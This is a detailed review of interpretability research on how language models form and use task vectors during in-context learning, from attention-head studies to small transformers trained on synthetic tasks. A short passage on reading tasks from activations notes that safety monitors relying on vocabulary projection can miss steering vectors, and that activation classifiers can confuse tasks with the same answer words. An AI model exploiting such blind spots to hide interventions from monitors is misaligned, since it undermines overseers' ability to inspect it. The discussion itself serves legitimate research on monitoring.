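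Results from two changes to the prompts support the separation. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the demonstrations' text, removing learning heads made little difference, presumably because no usable mapping remained. When they replaced the labels with numbers, removing learning heads still hurt performance, but removing the recognition heads found with the original labels had little effect.

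Classifying reviews by sentiment is the same task whether the answers are words or numbers, so heads that identified it as sentiment classification should have mattered in both cases. The result with numbers suggests that these heads deal with the answer words instead. It is less clear why they would be needed for "true" and "false" but not for 0 and 1, since both sets of labels differ from the ones used to find the heads.

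The researchers then built task vectors in the same way as function vectors, using the top 3 per cent of each kind of head, and added them to zero-shot prompts at the model's middle layer. Vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level reached with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads were much less effective. In Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, however, the two kinds of vector did equally well. The researchers note that these models already scored above 20 per cent without a vector, so they needed less help with recognition.

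Averaging puts learning heads, and any other head that retrieves part of the query, at a disadvantage in this test. If a head favours "positive" for good reviews and "negative" for bad ones, its average output favours neither.

Learning heads did produce the better vectors when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. A larger model rated the reviews out of ten, and in most models the reviews written with vectors from learning heads got the highest ratings. In Yi-34B, however, adding vectors lowered the ratings. Because the prompt asked for a positive or a negative review, the vector may have helped mainly by getting the model to write a review at all. Without a vector, Llama 3 8B sometimes answered with a list of questions about the purpose of reviews.

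### What this says about induction heads and earlier task vectors

Yang, Cho and Inoue argue that induction heads contribute to in-context learning mainly through recognition. In Llama 3 8B, the top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20 per cent for recognition, but only around the middle for learning, where they would fall by chance. Removing them had much the same effect as removing recognition heads.

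But the overlap partly reflects how they defined an induction head. They scored heads by their attention to the demonstrations' labels, whereas Yin and Steinhardt used repeated sequences of random tokens. A head that attends to labels and copies them will add a component in the direction of the answer words. The top induction heads also come earlier in the model, around layer 17 of 32 on average, compared with around layer 26 for the top recognition heads.

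The authors also see earlier task vectors as largely a product of recognition, because the main problem in zero-shot prompts is that the model doesn't know what kind of answer to give, and those vectors fix it. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) similarly found that demonstrations improve classification mainly by aligning hidden states with the vectors of the answer words.

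This account is convincing for classification vectors, but it can't cover every task vector. The tasks "next letter" and "previous letter" have the same possible answers, so Hendel and colleagues' vectors for them must have contained more than the set of possible answers.

### Splitting one vector into three parts

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, applied the same distinction to a single task vector. They obtained the vector by averaging how much the final token's hidden state changes when an instruction or a set of demonstrations comes before the query. They then defined two directions from the answer words' vectors:

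d_recognition = u_1 + u_2 + … + u_K

d_learning(y) = u_y − the mean of the other answers' vectors

K is the number of possible answers. For sentiment, the first direction is "positive" plus "negative", and the second is "positive" minus "negative". They projected the task vector onto these directions, giving more weight to differences that would change the probabilities of the answers. Whatever was left over became the residual. Finally, they reweighted the parts:

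v(α, β) = α · v_recognition + β · v_learning + v_residual

Setting both weights to 1 reproduces the original vector. An automated search tried 42 pairs of weights between 0 and 2 at each layer and kept the pair with the highest accuracy. The researchers then tested the best layer and weights on 500 new examples per task. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

| Task | Instruction vector, original | Reweighted | Demonstration vector, original | Reweighted |
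|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.4 | 84.2 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
| Subjective or objective | 55.2 | 61.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| Financial sentiment | 45.2 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| News topic | 14.8 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 67.6 |

All eight vectors improved, as did all eight in Llama 3.2 1B. But the comparison favors the reweighted vectors, because the researchers chose the layer that worked best for those vectors and tested the originals at the same layer. An original vector might have done much better at a different layer.

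Both results for film reviews came from the last layer, where a fixed vector can't supply the right answer for each review. To reach about 85 per cent, the hidden state for the bare review must already have favoured the right label over the wrong one. The vector only had to raise the two labels' scores above those of the rest of the vocabulary and correct any general bias between them. Kwon and colleagues' fixed vector at the final layer probably failed because they scored only the permitted labels, so raising those labels above other words made no difference.

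When the researchers added one part of the vector at a time, the recognition part mainly changed the model's preference for the answer words as a group, and the learning part changed the gap between right and wrong answers. The name "learning" still overstates what the second part does. In a task with two answers, it is one fixed vector that directly favours the same answer for every query, whereas a rule has to favour different answers for different queries. Horiba and colleagues plot two examples, and the best settings in both had a fairly small learning weight. They suggest that the hidden state may already distinguish the answers well enough. A small weight might also remove an unhelpful bias towards one of them.

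As a control, they repeated the search with random directions in place of the two they had designed. Random directions also improved accuracy. The gains were clearly smaller than those from the designed directions for vectors from instructions, but fairly close to them for vectors from demonstrations.

The success of random directions is surprising because, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, each one typically accounts for less than 2 per cent of a vector's length, so removing or doubling that part hardly changes the vector. Some of the gain may come from the search itself, which always includes the original weights and keeps the best of 42 attempts. On the examples used for the search, the result can't be worse than the original and will often be better by luck. Either way, better accuracy after reweighting is weak evidence that the vector is made of these parts. The separate effects on the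 scores are better evidence, although Horiba and colleagues caution that even these don't isolate the underlying processes.

The residual gets the least attention, but it may matter most for determining what a task vector holds. If the vector contains an abstract label for the task, or a signal that triggers later layers, this method would put much of that content in the residual, because neither has to point towards any answer word.

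### Why this is not the same as identity versus execution

A model can recognise the possible answers without knowing the task, so we shouldn't equate recognition with a vector that identifies the task and learning with one that carries it out. For example, Pan and colleagues used "True" and "False" as answers to questions about hate speech, about feminist views and about whether one sentence follows from another. A model could settle on those two words without knowing which of the three questions to answer.

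The meaning of "recognition" has also narrowed. For Pan and colleagues, it includes using existing knowledge to choose the right label, which is why models do better than chance even when the demonstrations have random labels. Yang, Cho and Inoue count only the shift towards the answer words as recognition, and everything that favours the correct word as learning. They identified their learning heads using correctly labelled prompts, where existing knowledge and the demonstrations support the same answer, so some of these heads may be applying existing knowledge rather than learning from the demonstrations.

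This explains why the learning heads come about nine layers before the recognition heads in Llama 3 8B. The model can distinguish good reviews from bad ones early on and promote the words "positive" and "negative" only near the end. The order would be odd if recognition meant identifying the task, because a model can't learn a task's rule before it has any idea what the task is. Recognition in the sense of promoting the label words is a late step in producing the answer, so it is closer to executing the task than to representing its abstract identity.

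The test in *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) has a similar problem. In a prompt that matched names with sports, Kim replaced the output of a late MLP with the output from another prompt. Replacements from a prompt of the same type preserved the demonstrations' full effect on average across eight models, while those from a different type preserved about 1 per cent. Kim concludes that these layers represent the abstract type of task. But the test measured the total probability of words in a category, such as foods, so it would give the same result if the layers represented only the kind of answer.

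Correct answers can also come from a model that hasn't worked out the full rule. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models with 24 to 72 billion weights enough examples to determine a rule about several attributes, each of which could be low, medium or high. The models often predicted new cases accurately but failed to state the rule, typically adding irrelevant attributes or allowing too many levels. They may have represented more than they could state, but their high accuracy didn't prove that they had the exact rule.

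Learning a mapping is also different from applying it. Gao and Gao traced both steps in models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers add the class of each sentence to the hidden state of the label that follows it, so each label token holds both the class and the label, such as "complaint" and "bar". This learning step leaves the rule spread over many tokens, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that a single vector did poorly on arbitrary categories. To apply the rule, the model first has to work out the class of the query. About 90 heads in later layers then attend to labels stored with the same class and copy them.

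The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. When every label in the prompt appeared only once, Qwen3-4B answered with one of those labels just 10 per cent of the time. Gao and Gao identified a direction in the hidden state that normally signals that a label has been repeated. Adding it to such prompts raised the correct label's margin by 0.95 to 1.75 in the 0.6B, 1.7B and 8B models, although in the 4B model the effect was clear only at double strength. The added vector does not encode which label goes with which class, so the models had already stored that information and needed only a signal to use it.

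## Tracing how later layers use the vector

If a task vector is a trigger, the layers after it perform most of the computation that produces the answer. If the vector already contains the answers, they should appear when an experimenter projects it onto the vocabulary, and the vector should work even when inserted at the last layers.

### Reading the vector as words

For translation from French to English in LLaMA 13B, Hendel and colleagues found "English" among the ten highest-scoring tokens, although the word appeared nowhere in the prompt. For naming the previous letter, the top ten included "alphabet" and "preceding". These words describe the task. But the translation list also contained "Mason", "immer" and "Santi", so someone who didn't already know the task would have struggled to tell that "English" was the meaningful entry.

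Function vectors in GPT-J more often projected to possible answers. Todd and colleagues found that the past-tense vector gave verbs such as "received" and the plural vector gave nouns such as "cards". The antonym vector instead gave words that suggest reversal, such as "negate", and the French vector gave nonsense.

They then tested whether these words explain what the vector does. They projected a function vector, kept the probabilities of its top k tokens, and searched for a new vector with the same projection:

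v̂ = the vector v that minimises CE(Q_k, D(v))

D(v) is the distribution over words that v projects to, and Q_k is the function vector's own distribution, restricted to its top k tokens. The cross-entropy CE is smallest when the two match. The table shows the percentage accuracy on zero-shot prompts after adding each vector.

| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens |
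|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalise | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The rebuilt vectors matched the top 100 tokens almost perfectly, yet on four of the six tasks they were only 4 to 6 per cent accurate. The top tokens therefore don't explain why most of these vectors work. The capitals task is a partial exception, perhaps because making city names more likely is a large part of that task.

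The losses that remain in the last column are harder to interpret. A vector in GPT-J has about 4,000 entries, so a perfect match on 50,000 token scores would determine its direction almost completely. The losses must therefore come mainly from the vector's length, which the projection discards, or from small errors on unlikely words, which cross-entropy hardly penalises. This would also explain why the capitals vector did worse when rebuilt from all the tokens than from 100. Todd and colleagues instead take the losses as further evidence that the vector contains something beyond its output words.

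### Why insertion fails in late layers

Function vectors abruptly lose their effect when added beyond about two-thirds of the way through the model, most sharply in the largest models. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers computation in the middle layers that is nonlinear, so no single matrix could reproduce it.

The second argument concerns cyclic tasks, which lead back to the starting word when repeated. If adding a fixed vector v to the vector for "big" gave the vector for "small", the same v would have to turn "small" back into "big", so 2v would be zero and adding v would do nothing. The days of the week raise the same problem after seven steps. Yet a single function vector made GPT-J answer "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a", and another made it answer the same three inputs with "Saturday", "November" and "y".

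The circular tasks rule out simple arithmetic on word vectors. The failure in late layers is weaker evidence for nonlinearity, because it shows only that later layers must transform the vector in some way. The failure may also be partly due to scale, since hidden states vary a lot in size between layers. A vector large enough to have an effect in layer 9 may be too small in layer 25.

### Training a vector directly

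To train a task vector, Yang and colleagues add a vector θ to a hidden state in a zero-shot prompt and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is the query and y is the right answer. The model's weights stay fixed, so in Llama 3.1 8B the training changes only 4,096 numbers. The table gives average accuracy on seven tasks, in per cent, with every vector inserted at layer 16 of 32. Four of the tasks are classification, and the others are capitals, capitalisation and antonyms.

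| Where the vector goes | From a hidden state | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, no demonstrations | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token, no demonstrations | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last token, eight demonstrations | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

Eight demonstrations without a vector gave slightly under 80 per cent. Layer 16 may not suit the extracted vectors, but the trained vectors also outperformed them at every other layer, including the late layers where function vectors fail.

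Training a vector uses many labelled examples, while extracting one involves no optimisation, so the comparison is uneven. A vector that outperforms the demonstrations also can't be just a copy of what the model gets from them. These experiments therefore show how a model can use a trained vector, which may differ from how it uses the one it forms in context. However, Yang and colleagues find that trained vectors move the hidden states towards those of a run with demonstrations.

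The trained vectors seem to depend heavily on the answer words. Yang and colleagues took a vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with the answers "true", "maybe" and "false", and tested it on the other six tasks. It reached 46 per cent on a similar task with the answers "true" and "false", and at most 1.3 per cent on the rest. Guessing between "true" and "false" would give 50 per cent, so the vector transferred the set of possible answers but apparently not the ability to choose between them.

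### Which heads read the vector

The fixed matrix that determines what an attention head copies is the product of two smaller ones. The value matrix W_V compresses a hidden state into a much shorter vector, and the output matrix W_O expands the result to full length. Together they form the head's value-output circuit. Leaving aside some rescaling, adding θ to the last token's hidden state changes the output of a later head by

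c · W_O · W_V · θ

where c is the attention weight from the last token to itself.

To test whether this route matters, Yang and colleagues summed W_O · W_V · θ over every head after the insertion point. They rescaled the sum to the length of θ and inserted it in place of θ. In Llama 3.1 8B, this restored much of the gain in accuracy. A similar sum over the MLPs restored far less.

The reconstruction also worked in four of seven other models, but failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. Even where it works, the test is indirect, because it ignores the attention weights and puts the combined output of many layers back at the start, where it passes through those layers again. A more natural version, which added each layer's share at that layer, worked less well. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences in scale between layers.

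They also ranked the heads by importance, multiplying the size of each head's output by how sensitive the right answer's probability was to that output. In every model, setting the top 10 per cent to zero reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. Some of these heads might be essential for answering the query with or without a task vector, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that they matter specifically for using the vector.

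In all eight models, the heads cluster just after the insertion point, and five models have a second group near the end of the network. These heads also attend more to the final tokens than random heads do, which makes sense because a head has to attend to the last token to copy the vector from it.

A vector can also change where the heads attend. The formula above omits this effect because it holds attention fixed. Changing attention so that a head retrieves information about the query may be the most natural way for a trigger to work.

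### Rotation towards the answer words

Yang and colleagues then asked whether one matrix could summarise everything the later layers do to the vector. They looked for a matrix W such that

W · θ ≈ h_final(with θ) − h_final(without θ)

where h_final is the last token's final hidden state. They fitted W on film reviews, using noisy copies of θ, because a single vector would reveal nothing about other directions. They then used W to design a new vector that should raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" together. Inserted into the model, it matched the trained vector's accuracy at most layers.

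Any such matrix combines a stretch with a rotation, and the rotation turns early vectors towards the answer words. Applying the rotation alone to an early vector changed the tokens it projected to from random ones to task-related ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors inserted before about layer 18 moved the hidden states towards the answer words only after several more layers, while those inserted after about layer 20 did so immediately. Hidden states in a run with demonstrations begin to line up with the answer words at the same depth.

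This evidence for linearity is fairly local, because W describes how the model responds to vectors near one trained vector, and many nonlinear functions look linear over a small enough range. The researchers also seem to have used fewer than 1,000 prompts, too few to determine all 16.8 million entries of W.

### Whether a linear path rules out a trigger

A task vector can depend on later layers even if they process it linearly. Suppose that hidden states have two entries and that the output layer raises the scores of the answer words in proportion to the second entry only. The task vector is (1, 0), and a later head adds the first entry to the second, which is a linear operation. If the vector enters before this head, it becomes (1, 1) and the scores rise. If it enters afterwards, it stays at (1, 0) and the scores don't change. Projecting (1, 0) onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal the answer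 words either. These two results therefore don't show that a vector triggers complicated processing, since it may need only a linear operation such as a rotation.

But a fixed rotation can't be the whole explanation for every task. If one matrix W applied to all queries, the vector would change the final hidden state by the same amount each time. Choosing between two words a and b would then depend on

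(h_query + W · θ) · (u_a − u_b)

where h_query is the final hidden state without the vector and each u is a word's vector in the output matrix. For the "next item" vector to work on every day of the week, this has to be positive when a is the next day and b is the previous one. If we add up the seven conditions, the terms with θ cancel, because each day appears once as the next day and once as the previous one. What remains is a requirement that the model already favours next days over previous days, on balance, without any vector. The "previous item" vector requires the opposite. One model can't meet both requirements, so no pair of fixed changes could make it do both tasks for the whole week.

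Todd and colleagues didn't report results for each day separately, but the vectors clearly worked in both directions on their examples. The capitals vector is also hard to explain as a fixed change, because it favoured different cities for different countries. Later layers must combine such vectors with the query.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. Yang and colleagues tested linearity on film reviews, where the model may already lean towards the right label and need only a push towards both labels, "positive" and "negative". Horiba and colleagues' success with a fixed vector in the last layer also suggests this. If so, the vector is closer to carrying out part of the task than to triggering it. "Trigger" fits better for tasks such as naming the next day or a country's capital, although the word may suggest too sharp a switch. Fitting W separately for each country would show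 how much the processing depends on the query.

### Steering without a readable answer

Nadaf's ten cases of steering without a readable answer come from tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, with each task worded in eight ways. Nadaf counted a vector as successful if its average accuracy was above 10 per cent, and an answer as readable if its first token was among the top ten more than 10 per cent of the time at the best layer of an ordinary zero-shot run. The table sorts all 72 combinations of task and model.

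| | Vector steers | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Two of the ten had the largest gaps between steering and projection accuracy. For naming capitals in the base Llama model, accuracy was 88 per cent from steering and 5.6 per cent from projection. For naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned version, it was 96 per cent from steering and 4.7 per cent from projection.

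These gaps are probably too large. The 88 per cent comes from the best of eight wordings, and the average over all eight was 66.5 per cent. One of the ten cases, naming an object's category in the base Llama model, averaged only 8.5 per cent, which is below the stated threshold. But a separate analysis in the same paper counts 14 cases rather than ten.

The scoring also favours steering. A steered answer counted as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas projection had to recover the answer's first token. Read literally, the steering rule would mark a model correct for naming the letter "a" even if it only repeated "apple". The first-letter task accounts for three of the ten cases.

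The results for capitals have another problem. At the last layer, vocabulary projection gives the model's own ranking of next tokens. But when Nadaf projected the base Llama model's hidden states during steering, the capital's first token was in the top ten at most 7.8 per cent of the time. If this included the last layer, either the model usually wrote something else before the answer, or the test looked for the wrong version of the token. "Paris" with a space before it is normally a different token from "Paris" without one. In either case, the test would understate how well the answer could be read from the hidden states.

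### Trying stronger decoders

Nadaf checked whether the answers were present in a form that the output layer can't read. In one check, Nadaf rescaled and shifted each entry of the hidden state before projecting it, but this recovered only one of the 14 cases. However, this correction can't undo a rotation, and Yang and colleagues found that rotation is the main change between early layers and the output.

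The other check used a small neural network, trained to predict the answer from the hidden state and tested on new inputs. It recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The control was an identical network trained on randomly reassigned answers, which left it no real relation to learn. For the first letter in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, the right answer was in the network's top ten predictions 91 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the control.

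Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tried. Three of them involve naming an object's colour, a task with only about eight possible answers. A network can fit nearly all of these into its top ten without using any information about the object. The controls averaged 93 per cent over the three cases, so the test could hardly have detected colour information even if it was there. The remaining two cases, one first-letter and one synonym, are thin evidence that the information was inaccessible to the decoders.

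There is better evidence that the vectors themselves are unreadable. On average, at most 3.5 per cent of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any item in the task. This seems to conflict with the past-tense verbs and plural nouns that Todd and colleagues found, but they used different models and extraction methods. Nadaf's vectors also often worked best in early layers, where Yang and colleagues' trained vectors were unreadable too.

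The answer often becomes readable in later layers of the steered run. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the readability of object colours from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. Llama and Gemma showed almost no change in the cases where projection had originally failed. Nadaf suggests that vectors in these two models work by redirecting attention or controlling the MLPs, though the scoring problems could explain some of the difference between models. In all six models, steering tended to work better on tasks with larger gains in readability, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.88.

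### Reading a task from an activation

An incoherent projection is therefore poor evidence that an activation has no effect on the task. Nadaf warns that safety monitoring based on vocabulary projection could miss such an intervention, and that someone checking a working vector this way might wrongly conclude that it was broken. Projecting hidden states several layers after the vector would catch some cases, but by then the projection may show the answer instead of the task.

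Nadaf's tests also looked for answers, such as "Paris", rather than descriptions of the task, such as "capital", so an activation could fail them and still identify the task. Li and colleagues' classifiers recognised tasks almost perfectly from hidden states, including many states that couldn't make the model do the task in another run. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each task and found that those for the same task pointed in similar directions.

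A monitor could use such regularities to recognise tasks it has examples of. It would be less reliable for unfamiliar tasks, and it could confuse tasks that use the same answer words. Yang and colleagues found that the trained vectors for the two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another were moderately similar, and they attribute this to the shared words "true" and "false". A classifier that relied on those words would look accurate until it was tested on a different question with the same two answers.

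## Checking the method in small models where the task is known

Nobody knows what form a task takes inside a large language model, or even whether "country to capital" is a single task there. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small transformer on data generated by rules they wrote. They then know which task produced each sequence and can calculate what an ideal predictor would do, so they can compare an extracted vector with the true task.

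### Encode, pool and decode

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew K tables before training and generated each training sequence from one of them. The chain is the task, the sequence so far takes the place of the demonstrations, and the current state is the query.

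A model can predict the next state in two ways. It can count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which of the K chains it is seeing and look up that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. Looking up the probabilities needs a shorter sequence but fails on new chains. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to look them up. With more chains, models first learned to count, using an induction head, and switched to lookup only after further training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains, models would never switch.

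The lookup circuit builds a task vector and uses it in three steps:

1. Encode: the first attention layer brings in the previous state, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ(s_(i−1), s_i).
2. Pool: the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, giving the task vector φ_n = (1/n) · Σ λ(s_(i−1), s_i).
3. Decode: the second MLP combines φ_n with the current state s_n to produce the probabilities of the next state.

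The first MLP is essential because it can give a pair of letters such as AB its own vector. If λ only added a vector for the first letter of a pair to a vector for the second, the average would be nearly the same for AAABBB and ABABAB, which contain the same letters equally often.

In a model trained on 128 chains, the researchers replaced the task vectors in one sequence (the target) with those from another (the source). The model then predicted as if it were applying the source sequence's chain to the target sequence's current state. This is stronger evidence than most patching results in large models, because the researchers could compare all the output probabilities with those of an ideal predictor. It also fits Hendel and colleagues' proposal that the vector specifies the task and later layers apply it to the query.

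The researchers also estimated the mutual information between the vector and the chain, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about the chain that the vector removes. For K chains, the maximum is log₂ K bits (7 bits for 128 chains), which is enough to identify the chain with certainty. The estimate rose towards this maximum during training. The calculation is approximate because it treats the vectors from each chain as normally distributed and the pairs in a sequence as independent. The graph leaves out the model with 64 chains, whose estimate fell late in training, probably because of the estimation method.

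### The vector as a posterior over tasks

A vector can distinguish the chains without being a label for them. It might record how often each pair of states occurred, and later layers could work out the chain from that. This would be close to a distilled example, because it summarises the sequence itself. Alternatively, the vector could hold a posterior, which is a probability for each known task given the evidence so far:

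α_k = P(sequence | task k) · P(task k) / Σ_j [P(sequence | task j) · P(task j)]

For example, suppose a model has learned two equally common chains that describe sunny and rainy days. In chain A the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8, and in chain B with probability 0.4. The sequence "sun, sun, sun, rain" has two repeats and one change. Its probability is proportional to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under A and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 under B, so the posterior is 0.57 for A and 0.43 for B. The chance of another rainy day is then 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.4 = 0.63.

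| Evidence so far | Posterior for A | Predicted chance of a repeat | Share of repeats so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 repeats in 3 steps | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 24 repeats in 30 steps | Over 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 180 repeats in 300 steps | Under 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With enough evidence from a known chain, the posterior puts almost all its probability on that chain, so it is practically a label. In the last row, where the chain is unfamiliar, the model assigns almost all the probability to B and predicts too few repeats. A vector that recorded the pairs would have given the right answer.

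An average over pairs can encode a posterior because each pair contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds in favour of A. Each repeat adds log 2, and each change subtracts log 3. The average doesn't contain the length of the sequence, though, so later layers would need to get the length from elsewhere to compute the right level of certainty.

To find out which content the vector holds, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the pair statistics from it. A vector built for one purpose will also reveal something about the other, so they scored each decoder against two reference points:

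score = (L_vector − L_same) / (L_other − L_same)

L_vector is the decoder's error on the model's task vector, L_same is the error on vectors optimised for the content in question, and L_other is the error on vectors optimised for the other content. A score below 1 means that the task vector holds more of the content in question than it would as a by-product of holding the other content. The score for pair statistics was never below 1. The score for the chain's identity was below 1 as long as the number of chains, K, was small enough for the vector's width. This supports the view that the vector holds the posterior in those models, but with more chains the test supports neither kind of content.

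The same circuit can also learn to use the statistics. The researchers built a simplified model with only the three steps above. When it trained on very many chains and its vector had at least about 100 entries (one for each pair of states), it predicted unseen chains nearly as well as counting would. When it trained on few chains, it memorised them, even if the vector was wide enough to hold a whole table. So whether a task vector identifies a known task or describes a new one can depend on how many tasks the model trained on.

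*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* gives a more direct test of the posterior. Its authors, Yan, Yang and Zhong, trained transformers on loaded dice, linear regression and Markov chains, with three tasks of each kind. They then checked whether hidden states followed the formula

h_t ≈ μ_t + Σ_k β_k · θ_k + ν_s

Here μ_t is the average hidden state at position t, θ_k is the vector for task k, and ν_s is a part that depends only on the current token. The weights β_k are non-negative and sum to one. Each θ_k is the hidden state's average difference from μ_t in long sequences of task k, so the task vectors sum to zero. In the weather example, θ_B would equal −θ_A, and after three steps the task part would be (0.57 − 0.43) · θ_A. The task part therefore stays near zero while the model is uncertain, and it moves towards one task's vector as evidence accumulates.

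The fitted weights closely followed the true posterior in all three settings. The formula fitted most layers well. However, it explained only 60 and 52 per cent of the variation in the last two layers of the Markov-chain model, where the part for the current token depends on the task.

The researchers also replaced the weights with random ones and calculated what the model should predict for each new mixture. For Markov chains, the divergence between the model's predictions and these targets fell from 0.23 to 0.06. When they relabelled the three task vectors or rotated them within the same plane, the divergence was still 0.14 to 0.20. So the output depends on both the weights and the exact directions of the task vectors. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had similarly found that, for a single process with hidden states, a linear projection of a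 transformer's activations closely matched the pattern of probabilities over those states.

### Retrieving a trained task and inferring a new one

A posterior over trained tasks helps little with a task the model has never seen. Yan, Yang and Zhong distinguish two modes of inference. The model can retrieve a trained task by updating its posterior over trained tasks, or it can infer a new task from statistics of the context. This resembles the distinction between task recognition and task learning, but here the researchers know exactly which tasks are new.

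They trained models on three major tasks, which made up 90 per cent of the data, and a varying number of minor tasks, which shared the rest. The models' predictions were closer to retrieval when there were few minor tasks, and moved towards inference from context as the number grew. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found a similar transition with linear functions, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports one across several artificial settings.

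More minor tasks also meant less data for each. When Yan, Yang and Zhong kept the data per minor task constant, the transition disappeared over the range they could test. Making the model wider only delayed it. Gibson and colleagues similarly attribute their lower threshold to a race during training between memorisation and the formation of the induction head, because having more chains slows only memorisation. They think the upper threshold comes from limited capacity, mainly in the decoding step.

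In models with many minor tasks, the two modes used different directions in the hidden state. The researchers subtracted either the task-vector directions or a second set at right angles to them. The table shows the damage as a percentage of the model's normal gain from context.

| Training data | Task-vector directions: major tasks | Task-vector directions: new tasks | Second set: major tasks | Second set: new tasks |
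|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 |
| Linear regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 |

The second set was optimised on minor tasks, so subtracting it predictably damages performance on unfamiliar tasks. The more informative result is that performance on the major tasks hardly dropped. A task vector made by averaging hidden states from familiar tasks could therefore miss most of what the same model uses on a new task.

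### When no usable vector forms

A model can also learn in context without forming a vector that works in another run. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trained small GPT-2 models on linear regression, where each task is a list of six hidden coefficients. The paper then took the hidden state at an output and inserted it at a special opening token in a prompt that contained only a query. With this vector, a three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for a random guess.

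This vector was an average over 50 prompts with the same coefficients. A vector from one prompt did no better than guessing, although the model could solve the task from one prompt in the normal way. The average may therefore represent the coefficients more cleanly than any single hidden state that the model uses.

The task vector appeared only when each output came directly after its input. When the researchers put an arrow between them, as Hendel and colleagues had done, none of the four extraction methods found a task vector. They suggest that a language model has learned what an arrow means from ordinary text, whereas in their small models it is a filler token.

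In the three-layer model the vector was usually in the second layer, but in models with five or six layers no single layer consistently held a usable one. The researchers think that deeper models can approximate the regression solution directly from the examples, without first storing the coefficients in one place. Widening the hidden state from 64 to 256 entries also weakened the vectors for regression. But it strengthened them for a task with nine possible rules for turning one token into another, where working directly from the examples is probably harder to learn.

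The researchers then added a second term to the training loss:

Σ_i [error on the next example, given the first i examples + error on a separate query, given only τ_i]

τ_i is the hidden state at a chosen layer after i examples. The second term rewards the model for putting everything it needs into this one vector. In eight-layer models, vectors did hardly better than guessing after ordinary training. After training with the extra term they worked about as well as the full prompt, provided the chosen layer wasn't too early, and ordinary in-context learning was no worse. The models also coped better with some unfamiliar prompts, such as ones in which the rule changed partway through, though the linear regression models coped worse when the inputs or coefficients were unusually large.

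So these models could use a single vector, but ordinary training didn't always lead them to form one. If extraction fails in a large model, the task information may be spread over several layers or tokens.

### Encoding and decoding emerge together

A task vector is useful only if later layers can respond to it. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied how a 12-layer transformer learns to form task vectors and respond to them. Each regression problem had 16 inputs, but only one of four fixed groups of four inputs affected the output. A model that identifies the group needs about four examples to solve the problem, while one that doesn't may need 16. The model's error therefore shows whether it is using the group.

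Early in training, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped. In the main run, one group separated first, and the error on its problems fell sharply. The other three separated later, and their errors fell too. The researchers also patched in average hidden states from other groups. While three groups still overlapped, exchanging their hidden states increased the error only slightly. Once all four had separated, a hidden state from any wrong group clearly increased the error.

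Han and colleagues infer that encoding and decoding depend on each other. This is plausible, since neither reduces the training loss much without the other, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. They also trained a model on several types of regression and found that the hidden states overlapped for the types it seemed to solve with the same algorithm. That would mean a model forms separate task vectors only when it has different algorithms to choose between. However, the paper's appendix reports clear separation in what seems to be the same experiment, so this result needs repeating.

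To test language models, the researchers defined task decodability as the share of hidden states whose task they could guess correctly from the state's ten nearest neighbours. They collected the hidden states from just before the answer. Some tasks were to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, and others were to apply an unnamed logical operation to two binary numbers. These tasks were hard to tell apart by subject matter.

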